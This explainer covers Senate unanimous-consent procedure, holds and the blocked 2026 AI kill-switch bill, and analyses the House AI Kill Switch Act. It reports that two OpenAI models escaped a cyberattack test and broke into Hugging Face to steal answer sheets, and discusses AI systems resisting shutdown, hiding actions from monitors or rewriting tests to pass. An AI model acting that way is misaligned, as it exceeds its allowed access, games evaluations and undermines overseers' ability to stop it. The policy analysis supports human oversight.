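# The Senate's Unanimous-Consent Attempt to Require an AI Kill Switch, and Why Such Fast-Track Bills Fail

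## How does a bill pass the Senate by unanimous consent?

The United States Senate can pass a bill by unanimous consent if no senator present objects. It passes much of its legislation this way, with little or no debate and no count of votes, but any one senator can block the request by saying "I object". On 16 September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. The bill would have required advanced artificial-intelligence models sold in the United States to have an emergency shutoff, or kill switch. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, so the request failed.

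Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate, which has 100 members. A bill normally becomes law when both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, so passing the Senate is one of three steps.

### Why the Senate works by consent

The Senate, unlike the House, has no motion that lets a simple majority end debate and move to a decision. Its Rule XIX lets each senator speak twice on any question in a legislative day, for any length of time. According to *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2026), from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service (CRS), the Senate generally cannot vote on a question while senators still want to make these speeches. Opponents who use this freedom to block a bill are filibustering. The formal remedy is cloture, a vote to limit debate that needs 60 senators for legislation and takes days to complete.

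Few bills are worth days of the Senate's time, so senators routinely give up their right to speak on minor ones and let them pass by unanimous consent. One example is a bill ordering a government report on esophageal cancer, listed in the Senate's floor log for 20 May (U.S. Senate, 2026). A senator who lets other people's small bills through can expect the same for their own.

The best available count of how much passes this way dates from 2010. *Disposition of Measures in the Senate without a Roll Call Vote*, by CRS analysts Heitshusen and Rybicki, covers every measure the Senate had approved since 1989. From 1989 to 2008, the Senate approved 11,218 measures and held a roll-call vote, in which the clerk records each senator's position by name, on only 717 of them. It approved about 93 percent without a recorded vote. For the Congress then sitting, the figure through 1 February 2010 was 94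 percent.

That figure covers more than bills passed by unanimous consent, although people sometimes quote it as the share of bills that pass that way. It also counts voice votes, in which senators call out "aye" or "no" together, and simple resolutions, which never become law. One such resolution, printed in the Congressional Record in August 2026, commends the Chicago Cubs baseball team on its 150th anniversary. The analysts counted only measures that passed, so the percentage doesn't show how often a senator asks for consent and fails to get it.

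Senators use the same words, "I ask unanimous consent", for two different purposes. Kennedy asked the Senate to pass a bill immediately. Other requests only set the terms for a later debate and vote, and these can be far more elaborate. In July 2023 the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, proposed one for that year's defense authorization bill. It provided for votes on three amendments, each needing 60 votes and each preceded by two minutes of debate, then a package of 47 more amendments, and finally a vote on the bill. A senator who disliked the bill could accept these terms and still vote against it. The U.S. Senate's *Calendar of Business* (2026) for 15 September, the day before Kennedy's request, lists a much simpler agreement, which set a cloture vote for 2:15 that afternoon on taking up a bill to regulate digital commodities.

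Once the Senate gives unanimous consent to *pass* a bill, opponents get no later chance to vote against it there, so for a senator who thinks the bill is wrong, objecting takes the place of voting no.

### The ordinary path: S. 2975

The PIPELINE Safety Act (S. 2975) went through the usual steps between October 2025 and April 2026. It renews the federal pipeline safety program for five years, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *PIPELINE Safety Act Passage Signals Key Step Toward American Energy Dominance*.

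**Introduction and referral.** Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, introduced S. 2975 on 6 October 2025 with one other Republican and two Democrats. Senate rules require three readings of a bill before passage, two of them before it goes to a committee. The first two usually take place on the day of introduction without anyone speaking on the floor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bypassing Senate Committees*. The parliamentarian, acting for the presiding officer, then sends the bill to the committee responsible for its main subject, which for S. 2975 was Cruz's committee.

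On 21 October the committee agreed to send the bill back to the full Senate with a rewritten text. Cruz formally reported it, with a written report, on 11 February 2026, according to the bill-tracking site Legilist.

**Calendar.** That same day the bill became number 331 on the Senate's Calendar of Business, the list of measures available for the floor. By custom, the majority leader decides which bills the Senate will try to take up, and many stay on the list until the Congress ends.

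A bill can skip some of these steps. Under Rule XIV, a senator can object to sending a bill to committee, which puts it directly on the calendar; at least 82 bills took that route in 2015 and 2016. The Senate can also agree by unanimous consent to take a bill from a committee that hasn't finished with it, as it did with the esophageal cancer bill on the day that bill passed. A bill can therefore pass by unanimous consent without any Senate committee having examined it, which is one reason a senator may want to look closely at colleagues' requests.

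**The hotline.** Before anyone asks for consent on the floor, party leaders check whether any senator would object. Each party's cloakroom, the staff office just off the Senate floor, sends its senators' offices a message saying that the leader wants to pass a bill by unanimous consent and asking anyone who objects to respond. Senate staff call this the hotline. In 2010, Heitshusen and Rybicki described it as an automated telephone system with a dedicated line in every office. By 2026, it consisted mainly of email, according to the Congressional Research Service.

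The request to hotline a bill often comes from its sponsor or the leaders of its committee, whose staff persuade doubtful offices, sometimes by changing the text. If no one in either party objects, the bill is "cleared". Silence counts as agreement, so cloakroom staff can't tell whether a senator who doesn't respond supports the bill or has never read it.

None of this is a formal action on the bill, and most of it happens out of public view. The public timeline for S. 2975 has no entries between 11 February and 29 April.

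On 29 April Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, asked for unanimous consent for the Senate to take up Calendar No. 331. The clerk read the bill's title aloud. Ernst then asked the Senate to adopt the committee's rewritten text, to treat the bill as "read a third time and passed", and to lay the motion to reconsider "upon the table". The presiding officer replied, "Without objection, it is so ordered." In the Congressional Record (2026), the official transcript, the bill's text fills about a dozen pages between the two requests, and almost all of the proceedings appear in the few lines before and after it.

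In the formula, the phrase about a third reading covers the last of the three readings the rules require. A motion to reconsider would let the Senate vote again on something it had just decided. Laying that motion on the table kills it, so the result is final.

A bill can pass by unanimous consent with only a presiding officer in the chair and one senator reading from a script. The Constitution requires a majority of senators to be present for business, but the Senate presumes that they are unless a senator asks for a roll of those present and it shows otherwise. A senator who opposes the bill but is absent is protected only if they told the leadership in advance.

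### Holds

A hold is a senator's advance notice to party leaders that he or she would object to a unanimous-consent request on a bill or nomination. No standing rule gives a hold any force. It works because the senator could object and then filibuster, and leaders would usually rather move on to something easier.

Senators began writing hold letters in the late 1950s, when Lyndon Johnson was majority leader, mostly to make routine scheduling requests. Holds have since become more powerful. In the CRS report *"Holds" in the Senate*, Oleszek (2017) sorts them by purpose. Senators place some holds only to get notice before a bill comes up. They use "choke holds" to try to kill a bill, and retaliatory holds to punish a colleague or an administration for something else. The "Mae West" hold, named for the actress's invitation to come up and see her some time, is meant to make the sponsor visit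 and negotiate. The leadership may not be able to tell at first which kind it has received.

For decades holds were secret, even from other senators, so a sponsor might not know whom to talk to about a stuck bill. Congress first tried to change this in 2007. The current rule dates from January 2011, when the Senate adopted *S. Res. 28* by 92 votes to 4. Under it, leaders are to honor a written notice of intent to object only if the senator lets the leader object in the senator's name and, within two days of session, submits a copy for publication in the Congressional Record and the Senate calendar. If the leader objects on the senator's behalf and the senator doesn't submit the notice for publication, the clerk is supposed to list the leader as the source.

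The published notices suggest that most holds are never disclosed. Oleszek counted 84 notices from 2007 through 2016, 29 of them from a single senator in the last two years. Two political scientists found 2,655 separate hold requests from 1985 to 1996 in the papers of Robert Dole, the Republican leader, or about 220 a year from one party. Senators' habits may have changed between those periods, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

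The rule's text explains much of this. It covers notices "in writing", and it has never been clear whether that includes a phone call to the leader, a remark in a corridor or an aide's reply to the hotline. The penalty for not publishing a hold also begins with an objection on the floor. If the leader hears about the hold and does not ask for consent, which is the purpose of a hold, there is no objection and no penalty. Enforcement also falls to party leaders, who depend on their members to tell them about holds in confidence. As of January 2017, the clerk had never listed a leader as the source of a hold.

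### Requests that nobody has cleared

A leader who knows of a hold will usually not ask for consent on the floor, but a sponsor may ask anyway. Any senator who has the floor can make a unanimous-consent request, even if it has not been cleared. An opponent then has to come and object in public, as the Congressional Research Service's *Holds on Nominations* (2023) notes of nominations. For the sponsor of a stalled bill, forcing an objection puts the opponent's name in the record, produces a speech and an argument on video, and occasionally leads to progress on the bill.

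Rand Paul made one such request on 29 April 2026, before the Senate passed the pipeline bill that day. He asked unanimous consent to take H.R. 1276, a House bill, from its committee and pass it at once. The bill would have lifted a federal restriction that prevented the city of Paducah, Kentucky, from handing over 3.5 acres to a youth club that had used the land for decades and wanted to own it.

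Cruz rose, "reserving the right to object", a phrase that lets a senator speak before announcing whether he will object. He complained that the House was holding up six of his bills and that Paul was blocking nearly 20 bipartisan bills from the Commerce Committee. He then asked Paul to modify his request so that the Senate would also pass H.R. 859, which would make sellers of internet-connected appliances disclose any camera or recording capability. Both bills would pass if Paul agreed, but if he objected to the change, Cruz would object to the original request.

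The presiding officer considered the modification first. Paul reserved the right to object, questioned how a refrigerator could spy on anyone who had not connected it to the internet, and objected. The presiding officer then asked about the original request, and Cruz objected. According to the Congressional Record (2026), the two senators agreed that the Paducah bill was harmless, but it still failed.

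Cruz said during the exchange that 99 senators supported the appliance bill, and a little later that 534 of the 535 members of Congress did. Neither number came from a vote. He was counting everyone who had not objected as a supporter, which is how the hotline works but is a poor way to measure opinion.

Paul's answer is relevant to September because it states a general position. He thinks unanimous consent suits local matters and honorary resolutions that senators agree on, but that a national regulation with fines for companies that disobey should go through debate and the normal procedure. His view has some merit, because unanimous consent skips the stage at which senators would test a mandate against objections, and the people who must obey a mandate have some claim to having it tested first.

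But the Senate does not apply the distinction, and Paul himself probably does not apply it consistently. The PIPELINE Safety Act passed later that day. It directs the Transportation Department to revise national rules on tank inspections, orders other new rulemaking and has a section on civil penalties. Paul could have stopped it by objecting, but he did not. He may have seen renewing an existing program as different from creating a new mandate, which would be a reasonable distinction. Procedurally, a bill is suitable for unanimous consent if all 100 senators tolerate it, for any reason.

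An opponent who reserves the right to object can also speak on almost any subject. When Paul made another request that afternoon, to authorize the new White House ballroom, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, reserved the right to object and talked about grocery prices, tariffs and the war with Iran.

### After the objection, and after passage

An objection blocks the request but does not defeat the bill, which stays in committee or on the calendar. The sponsor can ask again as soon as the next day, and the majority leader can still try to bring the bill up under the ordinary rules, which take more time. Any bill left unfinished at the end of the two-year Congress dies.

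When the Paducah bill, H.R. 1276, came up again in August 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked unanimous consent to pass it, and this time no one objected. Neither the land nor the case for transferring it had changed in the meantime.

Passing the Senate does not make a bill law either. S. 2975 reached the House at the start of May, and on 4 May the House held it at the desk, according to the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 2975*, meaning that the House had received the bill without sending it to a committee. Bills often go no further. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) tracks Senate bills that got past the committee stage in the three Congresses from 2017 to 2023. In the first, 44 percent passed the Senate, and 20 percent passed the Senate but never became law, so nearly half of the bills the Senate passed never became law. That share rose to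 more than half in the next Congress, when different parties controlled the two chambers, and fell to a little over a third in the one after that. These figures cover bills passed by any method, but most of them were probably passed by unanimous consent, since so few bills get a roll-call vote.

When both chambers and the president are willing, however, a bill can become law within days. The Senate passed one bill by unanimous consent on March 18, 2026, the day it was introduced. The House passed it without objection on March 19, and Legilist records it as Public Law 119-80 on March 20.

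## What happened to the AI kill-switch bill on 16 September 2026?

Kennedy made his request on a Wednesday evening, two days after the Senate returned from recess. Congress had by then been hearing about kill switches for eight weeks because of what two AI models did in July.

### The July break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. According to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, the models attacked Hugging Face to get the test's answer sheets.

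Days later, on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. It would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The title of the announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), links the bill to the break-in. Lieu said he wanted to prevent AI systems from causing "catastrophic harm", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

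Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act is separate from the House bill, which would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order a shutdown. Kennedy said his bill would leave that decision to the companies.

### The week of the request

The break-in was back in the news by mid-September. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) appeared alongside links to two other recent stories. One reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack. The other reported that most Americans saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity.

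The heads of the AI companies also said they were alarmed. On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said the industry must slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk added his support. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press that no industry or chief executive had ever asked him for regulation before.

President Trump took the other side. He claimed that a conspiracy was behind the talk of AI getting out of control, and argued that slowing down would help China, according to *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*, a report on the Senate exchange by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

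Kennedy's proposal was much narrower than the AI bills two other senators were promoting that week. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, had a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and planned a briefing with researchers for the same Wednesday. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had already introduced a bipartisan bill covering national security, civil liberties and protections for workers.

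Hardly anyone in Congress expected any of the three AI bills to move. The day before Kennedy's request, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* what lawmakers from both parties had told the Associated Press. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed things Congress had not finished, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we’re going to get AI done?" Even after two AI models had broken into another company, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

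### A bill with no committee behind it

Stanciuc also wrote that Kennedy planned to introduce his bill on Wednesday 16 September. If he did, he asked the Senate to pass it the same day, before any committee could hold a hearing on it or rewrite it.

The Senate sometimes passes a bill that fast, as it did in March, but normally only after no senator has objected through the hotline. There is little sign that Kennedy expected the bill to pass unopposed. Fox News's account of the day, republished by the Maryland radio station WFMD as *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), called the attempt a long shot.

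Paul's opposition, at least, was easy to predict. The bill was perhaps a few hours old and would have placed a new duty on developers of advanced AI, so it was the kind of national regulation that he had said in April should not pass by unanimous consent. It fit that description far better than the appliance bill he was blocking then.

### What Kennedy and Paul said

Kennedy told the Senate that his bill would require anyone who wanted to sell an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and each more capable version does the same. In the worst case, he said, a model could end up beyond effective human control. He wanted a way to "strike a balance between innovation and public safety".

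Kennedy did not claim to have "all the answers", according to News Facts Network's *Rand Paul Blocks Kennedy’s AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill in Senate* (2026). He offered the bill as one limited safeguard that Congress could adopt now, without first agreeing on a full set of rules for AI.

Paul objected. He said Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and that acting hastily could kill innovation and set the technology back by decades. He also thought the mandate was open-ended. He argued that AI would be everywhere in the economy, so the requirement might reach search engines or medical software, and he asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis."

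Kennedy's assurance that companies would control the switch addresses the fear of federal officials turning off private software, but it does not answer Paul's question about which software would need a switch. That depends on how the bill defines an advanced model.

Paul then made a counteroffer, asking Kennedy to replace the kill-switch proposal in his request with a bipartisan Senate committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Ted Cruz had made a similar move in April, when he asked Paul to add the appliance bill to Paul's request about land in Paducah, but Cruz was offering to let both bills pass.

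Kennedy refused, saying another study would only cause more delay. He had some grounds for saying so. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, brought lawmakers and technology executives together to outline a plan for AI, but according to WFMD, Congress has passed nothing since then to put guardrails on AI development.

Still, by refusing Paul's changed request, Kennedy gave up a possible small result that evening, although any other senator could have objected to that request too. According to these reports, Paul did not call the danger imaginary and was willing to put the Senate on record as investigating it. But accepting would also have let Paul look constructive while blocking the bill, which may be part of why Kennedy refused.

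Paul defended himself to reporters the next day. Because AI is "so pervasive", he argued, Congress should consult the industry and debate the details before writing rules for it. He called it "crazy" to come to the floor and "regulate an entire industry" in a single day.

"An entire industry" overstates the reach of a bill that, as Kennedy described it, imposes one duty on the sellers of advanced models. The Senate also could not have regulated anyone by itself that day, since the House and the president would still have had to agree. But Paul was right that the Senate would have finished its part in minutes, with no testimony from anyone who would have to build the switch. An ordinary hearing on Kennedy's bill would provide that testimony without a special study committee.

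Kennedy did not blame only Paul for the failure. He told Fox News that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything about AI. If so, other Republicans would have been happy to see the bill stopped, and Paul's objection meant they didn't have to oppose it publicly.

### One objection, no vote

One senator, Paul, blocked the bill by objecting. The 98 senators other than Paul and Kennedy took no recorded position, and had no reason to take one after the objection. Several news organizations got this slightly wrong. The Express Tribune, using an English-language report from Anadolu, said in its headline that the Senate had blocked the bill.

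Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill without a vote. The headline of Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report gets this nearly backwards, saying that a request for a vote on the bill was blocked. *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026), a Washington Examiner story from that evening, correctly names Paul as the senator who blocked the request, but "killed" overstates what he did to the bill.

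Paul's objection left the bill's status unchanged, so Kennedy could still pursue it in committee or ask for consent again. But he had little time, because the midterm elections were less than seven weeks away and the bill will expire if it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

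## What would the kill-switch bills require, and do the objections to them hold?

Rand Paul feared that a kill-switch law would reach a doctor's prescribing software. Whether it would depends on which models and companies the law covers. The House bill defines its terms in detail. The discussion of Kennedy's bill below relies on his own descriptions because a search did not find the bill's text, though the Senate may have published it.

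### What Kennedy described

On the Senate floor, Kennedy said anyone selling an advanced model would need a kill switch controlled by the company, The Express Tribune reported. His news release, which Targeted News Service carried that day, worded the requirement slightly differently, calling for "artificial intelligence developers to install an emergency kill switch".

If the duty falls on sellers rather than developers, it doesn't cover a company that uses its own powerful model only in-house or gives it away for anyone to download. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that one of the models in the July break-in was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released. A duty that begins with a sale might not have applied to that model.

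News reports don't explain how the bill defines "advanced", what would happen to a company that sold a model without a switch, or when the duty would start. As Kennedy described it, the bill would require companies to have a switch but would never require them to use it. A company could keep a misbehaving model running because customers were paying for it, and still comply. Kennedy may have accepted that to keep the decision away from federal officials. There is also a practical case for leaving the decision to companies, since the company running a model will often be the first to notice that something is wrong.

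### What the House bill would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is 15 pages long and would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, ten days before the bill was introduced, so the official print may differ slightly.

A company would have duties under the bill if it met three conditions:

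- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, or it operates a product that incorporates such a system.
- It makes that technology available to other people through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates took in at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. It prices computing at US cloud rates, so a developer with its own cheap chips gets no advantage. But as computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so a new model as powerful as one the bill covers today could fall below that threshold.

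The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could correct for that. It would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, DHS would do this through CISA, its cybersecurity agency. DHS would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI's national-security capabilities, and the way developers release their models. DHS could lower the thresholds, and the bill sets no minimum for them.

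By the same 90-day deadline, DHS would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to be able to do four things:

- stop the system from running (the bill's term is "inference", meaning the use of a trained model to produce output);
- cut off its users;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS has identified as a risk;
- shut the system down.

Ninety days is short for a federal rule, because agencies normally publish a draft and take comments on it first. DHS would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down. Companies could therefore have a binding duty for three months before seeing the government's advice on how to meet it.

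The bill's text is weaker than its publicity on graded controls, which would let a company slow or restrict a system before resorting to a full shutdown. According to Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of AI systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". In the text, throttling appears only on a second list, of measures that DHS must consider but need not require. That list also includes disabling one capability of a system and moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

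A covered company would have to report a "covered incident" to DHS within 15 days of learning of it. An incident would qualify if conduct that the developer or operator did not intend killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage. Three other kinds of incident would qualify even if they caused no harm: interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down; a system concealing its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

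The bill defines loss of control very broadly. It gives alarming examples, such as a system that changes its safety restrictions without permission or gains unauthorized access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but these don't limit the definition. An AI agent that rewrites a test so that its code passes is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. Read literally, the bill could require companies to report such incidents constantly, and the serious reports might get lost among the trivial ones. The public might not see any of them, because the bill exempts nonpublic information in the reports from freedom-of-information laws.

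DHS may issue an emergency order to the company once it determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident has occurred. Any covered incident would be enough, although Tom's Hardware describes this as a power to respond when a model "causes catastrophic harm". The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and it can go as far as a full shutdown. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. DHS must verify compliance, for example by an audit or inspection, and report to Congress.

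A company that disagrees with an order has 48 hours to petition DHS to reconsider, but it must obey in the meantime. If DHS doesn't decide within five days, the petition fails. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill sets no expiration date for orders.

DHS can use this power only after an incident, and it needs to know that one has happened. A company could wait until day 15 to report one and still comply with the law. In a fast-moving emergency, DHS would have to rely on the company reporting early or hear about the incident from someone else.

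A company that violated the section could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the part on emergency orders. For a company right at the revenue threshold, the higher maximum is 4 percent of its annual revenue from the technology for each day of violation. DHS would have to offer a hearing before imposing a penalty and consider good faith, among other factors. A trivial violation or technical defect would not count if the company fixed it within 30 days of discovering it.

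| | AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (Lieu and Moran) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | "Advanced" models; definition unclear from news reports | Systems developed with over $100 million of computing power |
| Companies | Sellers or developers, depending on the description | Those offering the technology to others and earning at least $500 million a year from it |
| Duty | Have a kill switch | Be able to stop the system, cut off users, suspend accounts and shut down; report incidents in 15 days |
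| Who may use the switch | The company | The company, or DHS by order after an incident |
| Maximum penalty | Unclear from news reports | $2 million a day; $20 million a day in connection with an emergency order |
| Start | Unclear from news reports | DHS rule due 90 days after enactment |

### Would doctors need a kill switch?

Applying each bill to some actual kinds of product is a fair way to test Paul's complaint that the mandate was open-ended.

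The developer of a frontier chatbot such as ChatGPT would almost certainly meet all of the House bill's conditions, and it is hard to imagine a definition of "advanced AI model" in Kennedy's bill that would exclude the chatbot.

Paul also mentioned search engines, and he was right that a shutdown requirement could reach them. The House bill covers a search company if it has built a frontier model into its results and earns enough from it. The consequences look mild, though, because the company would have to be able to turn off the model, and the search engine could presumably go back to listing links.

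Suppose a software company builds a prescribing tool on another company's frontier model and sells it to hospitals. Under the House bill, the frontier developer must have the switch. The software company meets the first condition because its product incorporates the model, and it meets the second if hospitals use the tool as a hosted service. But it has no duty unless it also earns $500 million a year from the technology. A hospital that merely uses the tool has no duty, and neither do its doctors.

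The bill could still cover a small medical-software company that belongs to a giant AI developer, because it counts affiliates' revenue. Even then, the company would only need a way to turn off software it already runs for its customers, which is a much smaller job than Paul's question suggests.

Kennedy's reported description of his bill doesn't settle which companies would need a kill switch, so Paul's question was reasonable. The bill might treat the software company's product as a medical tool, in which case only the frontier developer would need a switch. Or it might treat the product as an advanced AI model sold for medical use, in which case both companies would need one. If the duty falls on "developers", someone would also have to decide whether adapting another company's model counts as developing one.

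The House bill would not cover a small firm with its own model. A firm that spends $2 million training a model to sort legal documents is far below both thresholds. If it instead downloads a large model and adjusts it, DHS might count the original developer's computing costs toward the $100 million threshold, but the firm's modest revenue would still exempt it.

The revenue test also excludes companies that train frontier models but have low revenue. A new lab could spend $300 million on training a frontier model and have no duties until the year after its revenue reached $500 million. A lab that used such a model only for its own research would have no duties at all, because it wouldn't be offering the model to anyone. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about losing control of AI, and it is the opposite of the problem Paul described. DHS could narrow the gap through the yearly updates.

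Whether Kennedy's bill would cover small firms depends on how "advanced" is defined. A definition based on what a model can do could cover more of them every year, as once-expensive abilities become cheap. The bill would exempt most small firms if it used computing costs instead, as the House definition does.

Paul's worry is sound about Kennedy's bill as Kennedy described it, but it would mostly not apply if the text turned out to have thresholds like those in H.R. 9917. It is mostly wrong about H.R. 9917 itself, except when it comes to the yearly updates. DHS could use these to cut the revenue threshold from $500 million to $5 million without another vote in Congress, provided it had considered the cost to small businesses. A future administration probably wouldn't go that far, but a senator who distrusts federal agencies has little reason to rely on that. Congress could prevent this by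 writing minimum thresholds into the bill.

### What happens to the people using the model?

The hospital may not have to build a kill switch, but it would lose the prescribing tool if DHS ordered the frontier developer to shut down the tool's underlying model, because every product built on that model would stop working. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern for businesses that would need to keep operating after an order. The more widely people use a model, the more harm a sudden shutdown could do, and the models the bill covers are among the most widely used.

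The obvious reply is that DHS would not have to choose between doing nothing and turning everything off. It could have the company suspend the accounts involved in an incident, or restrict a dangerous capability and leave the rest of the model alone. The bill also mentions moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version, which is what the hospital would want. (An earlier version might have the same flaw, but often it would not.)

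The bill's text supports this reply less well than it should. When DHS writes its rule on what companies must be able to do, it has to consider backups and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill does not repeat those instructions for emergency orders. An order has to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill contains no instruction to weigh the incident against the damage the order itself would cause. A sensible official would do so anyway, but the hospital has no right to advance warning, and only the developer can petition.

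These objections are reasons to rewrite the part on orders, but much weaker reasons to have no switch. Hosted software sometimes fails by accident, so a hospital that relies on it for prescriptions needs a backup whether or not Congress passes anything. And if a model were doing serious damage, its users would hardly be better off if the developer couldn't stop it.

Kennedy's version avoids part of the problem because the company would make the decision, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to cut off its own customers. This would help protect the hospital from a hasty shutdown, but it would also make a necessary shutdown more likely to come late.

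### Can a switch reach every copy?

An AI kill switch would in practice be a set of controls and procedures. Companies can turn off individual servers, but a powerful AI system runs across many computers, and "there's no actual red button that can shut off AI," according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The House bill reflects this by listing what a company must be able to do, without prescribing a device.

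That works for a model that the company hosts, but not for one whose weights anyone can download. Once people have copies, they can run them on their own machines, and the developer can't turn those machines off or take the copies back. The developer could stop offering the download, but that wouldn't affect the copies already in use.

The House bill mostly avoids this problem. It covers a company only if the company offers its technology through a hosted service, a programming interface or a "similar mechanism". Posting a file for download does not seem similar to those, so a developer that only publishes weights would probably have no duty under the bill. One that also sells a hosted version would need a switch for that version. The bill does require DHS to consider how companies make model weights available when it updates the definitions, so DHS could try to cover downloadable models,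 but it would then have to explain how their developers could comply.

Kennedy's bill could have a harsher effect. If a company may not sell an advanced model without a working kill switch, and no switch can work on a copy in someone else's hands, the bill would effectively ban the sale of downloadable advanced models. But if "sell" excludes models that developers give away, the bill might not affect most downloadable advanced models. A committee hearing could bring out this difference, which matters to developers and the businesses that use their models.

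This objection holds, and better drafting can't remove it entirely. A shutdown requirement works only for models that stay under their developer's control, so supporters can't honestly describe it as a way to stop every dangerous AI system. It can still be worth having, because it's important to be able to stop a hosted model with hundreds of millions of users.

A sufficiently capable system might also resist shutdown, Semafor notes, and Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop one designed to evade them. The House bill would treat interference with a shutdown as itself an incident. That could give DHS an early warning while other controls still worked, but it would not help much if they had all failed.

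### The exception for tests

Under the House bill, an event is a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. The exception makes sense for ordinary tests, because a developer would have good reason to test less if it had to file a report, and risked a shutdown order, every time it provoked a model into hiding something.

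The July break-in that made kill switches an active issue in Congress began as a test, so on one reading of the bill it would not have counted as an incident. Under that reading, OpenAI would not have had to report it and DHS could not have issued any orders.

A decent argument for the other reading is that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs and were attacking another company's real systems. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and a company's lawyers could argue that the evaluation was still under way. It would be unwise to leave lawyers to settle this during an emergency.

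Lieu and Moran introduced their bill the same week OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but the text's drafting stamp is from the week before, so the drafters probably wrote the exception without this kind of accident in mind. A sentence ending the exception as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test would close this gap and still protect ordinary testing.

The exception applies only to incidents. A covered company would also have to be able to stop its covered systems during tests, because it would have to maintain that ability whether or not an incident occurs.

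### Is the duty as modest as supporters claim?

Supporters present the House bill as a basic precaution. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* calls it an important step toward making sure people have "a foot ready at the brake" as companies deploy advanced AI. The group, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, stresses that the requirement would apply to large companies.

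For hosted models, the engineering part of the duty looks modest. A company that sells access to a model already needs to be able to close the accounts of customers who break its rules, and to take a faulty model offline and replace it. Those are most of the abilities on the House bill's mandatory list. Axios reported six days before Kennedy's request that AI companies were already building emergency brakes.

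Even if companies can already do all this, a law would still add something, partly because they can drop a voluntary safeguard when it becomes inconvenient, for example when they are racing a competitor or want their agents to run for weeks without interruption. A legal duty would also apply to the next company to become large, which may be less careful than the current ones.

But a law adds little if nobody checks that the switch works. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a November 2026 commentary from Bureau of AI, objects that the evidence needed to trigger emergency powers of this kind is unclear and that the shutdown procedure may never have been tested. H.R. 9917 is open to both criticisms. Its definition of loss of control is too vague for an official to know when to act. It requires DHS to verify a shutdown after ordering one and lets DHS investigate earlier, but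 it does not require companies to practice. A company could keep an untested switch for years and discover in an emergency that it did not work. DHS could probably add a yearly drill to its rule, or Congress could require one.

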